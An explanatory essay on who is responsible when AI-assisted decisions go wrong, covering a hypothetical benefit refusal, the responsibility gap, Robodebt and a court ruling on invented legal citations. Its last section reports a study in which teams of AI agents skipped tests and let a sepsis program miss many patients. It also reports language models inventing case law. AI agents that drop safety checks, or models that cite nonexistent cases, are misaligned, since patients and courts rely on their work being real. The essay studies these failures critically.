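A regulator can establish how an organisation reached a decision without settling who is responsible for it. People often disagree about this because "responsible" has several meanings. It can mean having caused a harm, deserving blame for it, having to explain it or having to pay for it, and each of these may apply to a different party.

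### One refusal, four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a public agency refuses a housing benefit to Maria, a seasonal worker who is entitled to it. An AI system treated her summer wages as year-round income and recommended refusal. The developer knew of this weakness and mentioned it in the manual. The agency bought the system without testing it on its own claims. A manager allowed caseworkers four minutes per claim, and the caseworker handling Maria's claim accepted the recommendation.

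| | Helped cause the refusal? | Deserves blame? | Has to explain? | Has to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | If the warning was too obscure | How it tested the system | The agency, if their contract says so |
| Agency (the buyer) | Yes | For skipping the test | The refusal, to Maria | The benefit it owes Maria |
| Manager | Yes | If four minutes was clearly too short | The time limit | Usually nothing |
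| Caseworker | Yes | Only if they could have spotted the error | What they checked | Usually nothing |
| AI system | Yes | No, on most views | No, though it may supply records | No, because it owns nothing |

All five helped cause the refusal, but blame also depends on what each could have known and done. If the caseworker's screen showed only the recommendation, they had no way to find the mistake. The agency owes Maria the money even if nobody there deserves blame, because she was entitled to it all along.

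### Errors that nobody could predict

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible as long as it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it is defective.

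A machine that keeps learning during use does not fit this division. Matthias describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The operator gave no such command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust. He thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it faces a responsibility gap.

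The argument is strongest for systems that learn without supervision while in use. Many organisations use models that stay the same between updates, so they can test each version before using it. Maria's case is not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the developer had found the weakness and the agency could have found it too.

Organisations can also prepare for errors they cannot predict individually. Matthias objects that knowing how often a machine fails does not guarantee against a particular failure. But *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) argues that executives can be responsible for a specific mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. An agency that knows its system wrongly refuses three claims in 100 cannot predict which three, but it can decide beforehand who will hear appeals and who will correct the system.

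Thompson proposes naming people to monitor how an organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, when they find a fault. If they neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the harm. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best often depend on colleagues for their information.

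*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) identifies a limit to assigning duties in advance. When AI agents produce decisions faster than people can verify them, the person who approves a decision no longer understands it. At four minutes per claim, Maria's caseworker handles 120 claims in an eight-hour day. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the caseworker has time to check only 24 of them, even if formally responsible for all 120.

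The paper concludes that better tools cannot restore personal responsibility under these conditions, so organisations have to slow the work down, share ownership of the results or accept liability for an autonomous system. This is plausible for individual decisions, but whoever chose to process 120 claims a day can answer for that choice. A true responsibility gap would remain only for harms that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and insurance or public funds could still compensate the victims.

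### Many hands

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when everyone controlled their own part of the work. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls this the problem of many hands, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson asks what each person contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, and rejects the common responses of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the whole group.

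In his 2017 essay, Thompson uses this test to reject some familiar excuses. An official may say that someone else would have done the same. If that excused one official, it would excuse each of the others, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. "I had no choice" usually means that the options were unpleasant. For example, Maria's manager may have had to cut costs but could still have warned the agency that four minutes was too short.

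Even so, the harm may be much greater than the combined faults of the individuals involved. If small oversights by ten people together deprive 10,000 claimants of their benefits, no fair punishment of those ten would match the damage. Thompson therefore accepts fining organisations or making them pay compensation, and objects only to holding them responsible instead of individuals. He proposes named overseers for such cases, but this works better for preventing future failures than for deciding who was to blame for a past one.

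### Blaming the nearest person

When many people contribute to a failure, the one closest to it may get most of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of a human operator who had only limited control over it.

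One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators relied on a misleading one, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters. News coverage focused on human error. A presidential commission recommended better control room design but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

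Elish's examples show that operators can take blame that belongs partly to others, but a few famous accidents cannot show how often this happens. The operators had also made real mistakes. In another of her examples, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. US safety investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. She deserved some of the blame, but charging only her fits Elish's account.

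*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly how observers divide blame. Participants judged hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less than the person. The second result supports Elish's concern about shared failures, but the first shows that people don't automatically blame the human.

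In a radiology experiment, the AI's answer affected how people judged the doctor. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked roughly 1,300 people to imagine themselves as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had been involved and what it had found. The table shows the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist.

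| | No AI | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each case. Blame fell only slightly when the AI had made the mistake too, but rose considerably when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI. Radiologists who expect this reaction have a reason to accept an AI's warnings even when they think the warnings are wrong. However, participants judged only the radiologist, so the experiment does not show how they would have divided blame among the radiologist, the hospital and the developer. Observers may spread blame more widely when they can. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites research by Noh in which laypeople distributed responsibility across networks of people and AI systems.

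### Meaningful human control

One way to avoid unfair blame is to ensure that the people who answer for a system actually control it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may lack the information, options or ability to respond properly. They set out two conditions for control, originally for autonomous weapons but intended for other uses too.

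Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in a situation, and to behave differently if the relevant facts change. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The system that assessed Maria had a similar fault, because it responded to a few months of wages when it should have responded to her actual income over the year.

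Their "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Developers might know a system's limits but assume that caseworkers will catch its mistakes. The caseworkers might accept that responsibility but overestimate the system. Nobody then meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap even though every post is filled. An agency could close it by training caseworkers in the system's limits, or by making someone who already knows them answer for the results.

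These conditions help explain why the oversight that many laws require can fail. They are less useful as a test for inspectors, because they do not specify how reliably a system must respond to the right reasons, or whose reasons count. The formal definition of tracing also requires understanding but not the power to stop the system, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect someone to be able to prevent harm. Control does not guarantee good conduct either, because, as they note, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon in an unlawful attack may be fully in control of it.

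### Holding the AI system responsible

Some people defend holding AI systems themselves accountable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that this would be useful when an AI agent can cause significant harm, although it would also accept holding an associated party, such as the owner, accountable. The argument is strongest when an agent keeps operating and nobody can identify its owner. The law already lets companies own property and owe damages, and it could similarly require an AI agent to hold money to compensate people it harms.

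That arrangement would help with payment but not with blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that the law cannot hold an AI responsible because an AI lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity. Legislators could grant it personhood, but most writers doubt that punishment or criticism would mean anything to a system that cannot suffer from or care about either. An AI's explanation may help an investigator, but the system has nothing to lose if the explanation is false.

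Making AI systems liable could also protect the people behind them. A developer could give a risky system a small fund and leave victims to sue it after the money had run out. In Maria's case, an agency can pay and managers can explain what happened, so she would gain nothing from suing the software.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that accountability can fail even when a system is easy to understand. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to find and recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme relied on fixed rules, not machine learning. One rule, income averaging, spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year.

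For example, a hypothetical student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 in total, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads that income over all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each. The student therefore wrongly appears to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, and receives a demand for repayment.

Through the Robodebt scheme, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the royal commission, a powerful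 public inquiry, as calling the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Several groups could have stopped it:

- Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials and ministers could have acted on that advice or sought a firmer opinion.
- Caseworkers could have checked people's actual earnings, but the scheme largely removed them from the process.
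- Tribunal members ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not ask for a second review by the tribunal, which would have led to a published decision, and continued to use the method.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether the scheme was lawful. According to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the royal commission strongly criticised the Ombudsman's office.

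The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It later cancelled debts and settled a class action, so taxpayers bore much of the cost. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that officials and former ministers had to explain themselves publicly to the royal commission, which heard from 115 witnesses.

Assigning blame took much longer. In 2023, the Robodebt royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). Robertson (2025), in *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*, records that the NACC decided in June 2024 not to investigate, essentially because it thought an investigation would add no value in the public interest. The NACC later investigated, and announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

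Both were senior public servants. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* quotes the finding that there was too little admissible evidence to prove the alleged offences against them. The investigation cleared Scott Morrison, the responsible minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, of corruption. It found that shortcomings in the departments explained his failure to realise that official advice was misleading. Corruption is a narrower charge than poor judgement or neglect, so the findings do not mean the other four did nothing wrong.

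Lawyers, officials, ministers and watchdogs each had part of the responsibility for Robodebt, which fits Thompson's account. Robodebt was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the rule did what officials intended, and he holds that the programmer of a conventional system controls its behaviour in every detail and can rightly answer for its errors. The moral crumple zone fits less well than Thompson's account because the scheme left few caseworkers to blame. The burden fell first on the people who received the demands, who often had to disprove debts from years earlier.

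The Robodebt royal commission recommended making the rules and algorithms of automated systems available to independent experts, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. This would have helped to expose income averaging, but it would not have been enough to stop the scheme, because lawyers and tribunal members had already identified the problem.

### Invented cases in the High Court

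In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales ruled on two sets of false legal citations in a single judgment, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. The court took only weeks to decide who should be held responsible for these errors by large language models, although such models are far less predictable than Robodebt.

One court case involved a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank. The claimant used AI tools and other online sources for legal research, and his solicitor submitted the results to the court without checking them. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The claimant could have prevented this, but the solicitor had the professional duty to do so and could have looked up each case. The solicitor admitted the failure, and the court referred him to the profession's regulator.

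The other concerned a homeless man seeking accommodation from a London council. His very junior barrister cited five cases that did not exist. The council's lawyers could not find them and asked for copies, but the law centre representing the man dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI, but the High Court later concluded that she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it, so this case is less clearly an AI failure.

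The court referred her to her regulator but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because of questions about how others had trained and supervised her. It also said that guidance on AI was not enough, and that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms would have to take practical measures. In similar cases, the court would ask whether they had done so. This is close to Thompson's proposal, because the court told particular people beforehand what they would have to answer for.

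Neither lawyer could have predicted which cases an AI would invent, but this did not create a responsibility gap, because lawyers already had a duty to check what they submit to a court. Enforcing that duty was also fairly easy, because a legal database shows within minutes whether a case exists and an opposing party has good reason to look. By contrast, a benefit claimant may not know that a computer averaged their income, and an official who suspects an error may have no comparable way to check it.

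### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Responsibility can also get lost among AI systems that work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight coders.

One task was to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to identify at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

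Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients and to try to fix it. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the average gap. But the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so this figure does not prove that they caused the gap.

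They then tried different ways of organising the teams. In one, they appointed a coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety document for everyone. The next table shows the average improvement in the safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The second task was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation.

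| | Sepsis | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

A safety lead alone made a large difference on the sepsis task but no clear difference on news articles. Combining the lead with the document worked most reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder they were personally responsible for the system's safety did not close the safety gap either. Higher safety scores had a downside, because safer programs generally treated more patients at greater cost.

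These results may not carry over to people. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, and the lead could start editing other agents' work as soon as it received the instruction, whereas a human safety lead may lack the time, expertise or standing to overrule colleagues. The agents also had no careers to protect. A person who expects blame might check more carefully, or might hide a problem. Colleagues might stop checking because safety has become someone else's job. All five models came from Anthropic, so the results may not apply to all AI teams.

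The experiment gave the lead information and authority but imposed no penalty for failure, so it did not test accountability. An employer could test authority and accountability in human teams by randomly varying whether a team has a safety lead, whether that person can stop the work and whether they must later explain any errors. The employer would have to count the problems the whole team finds, because the team may be no safer if the lead finds more but colleagues find fewer.
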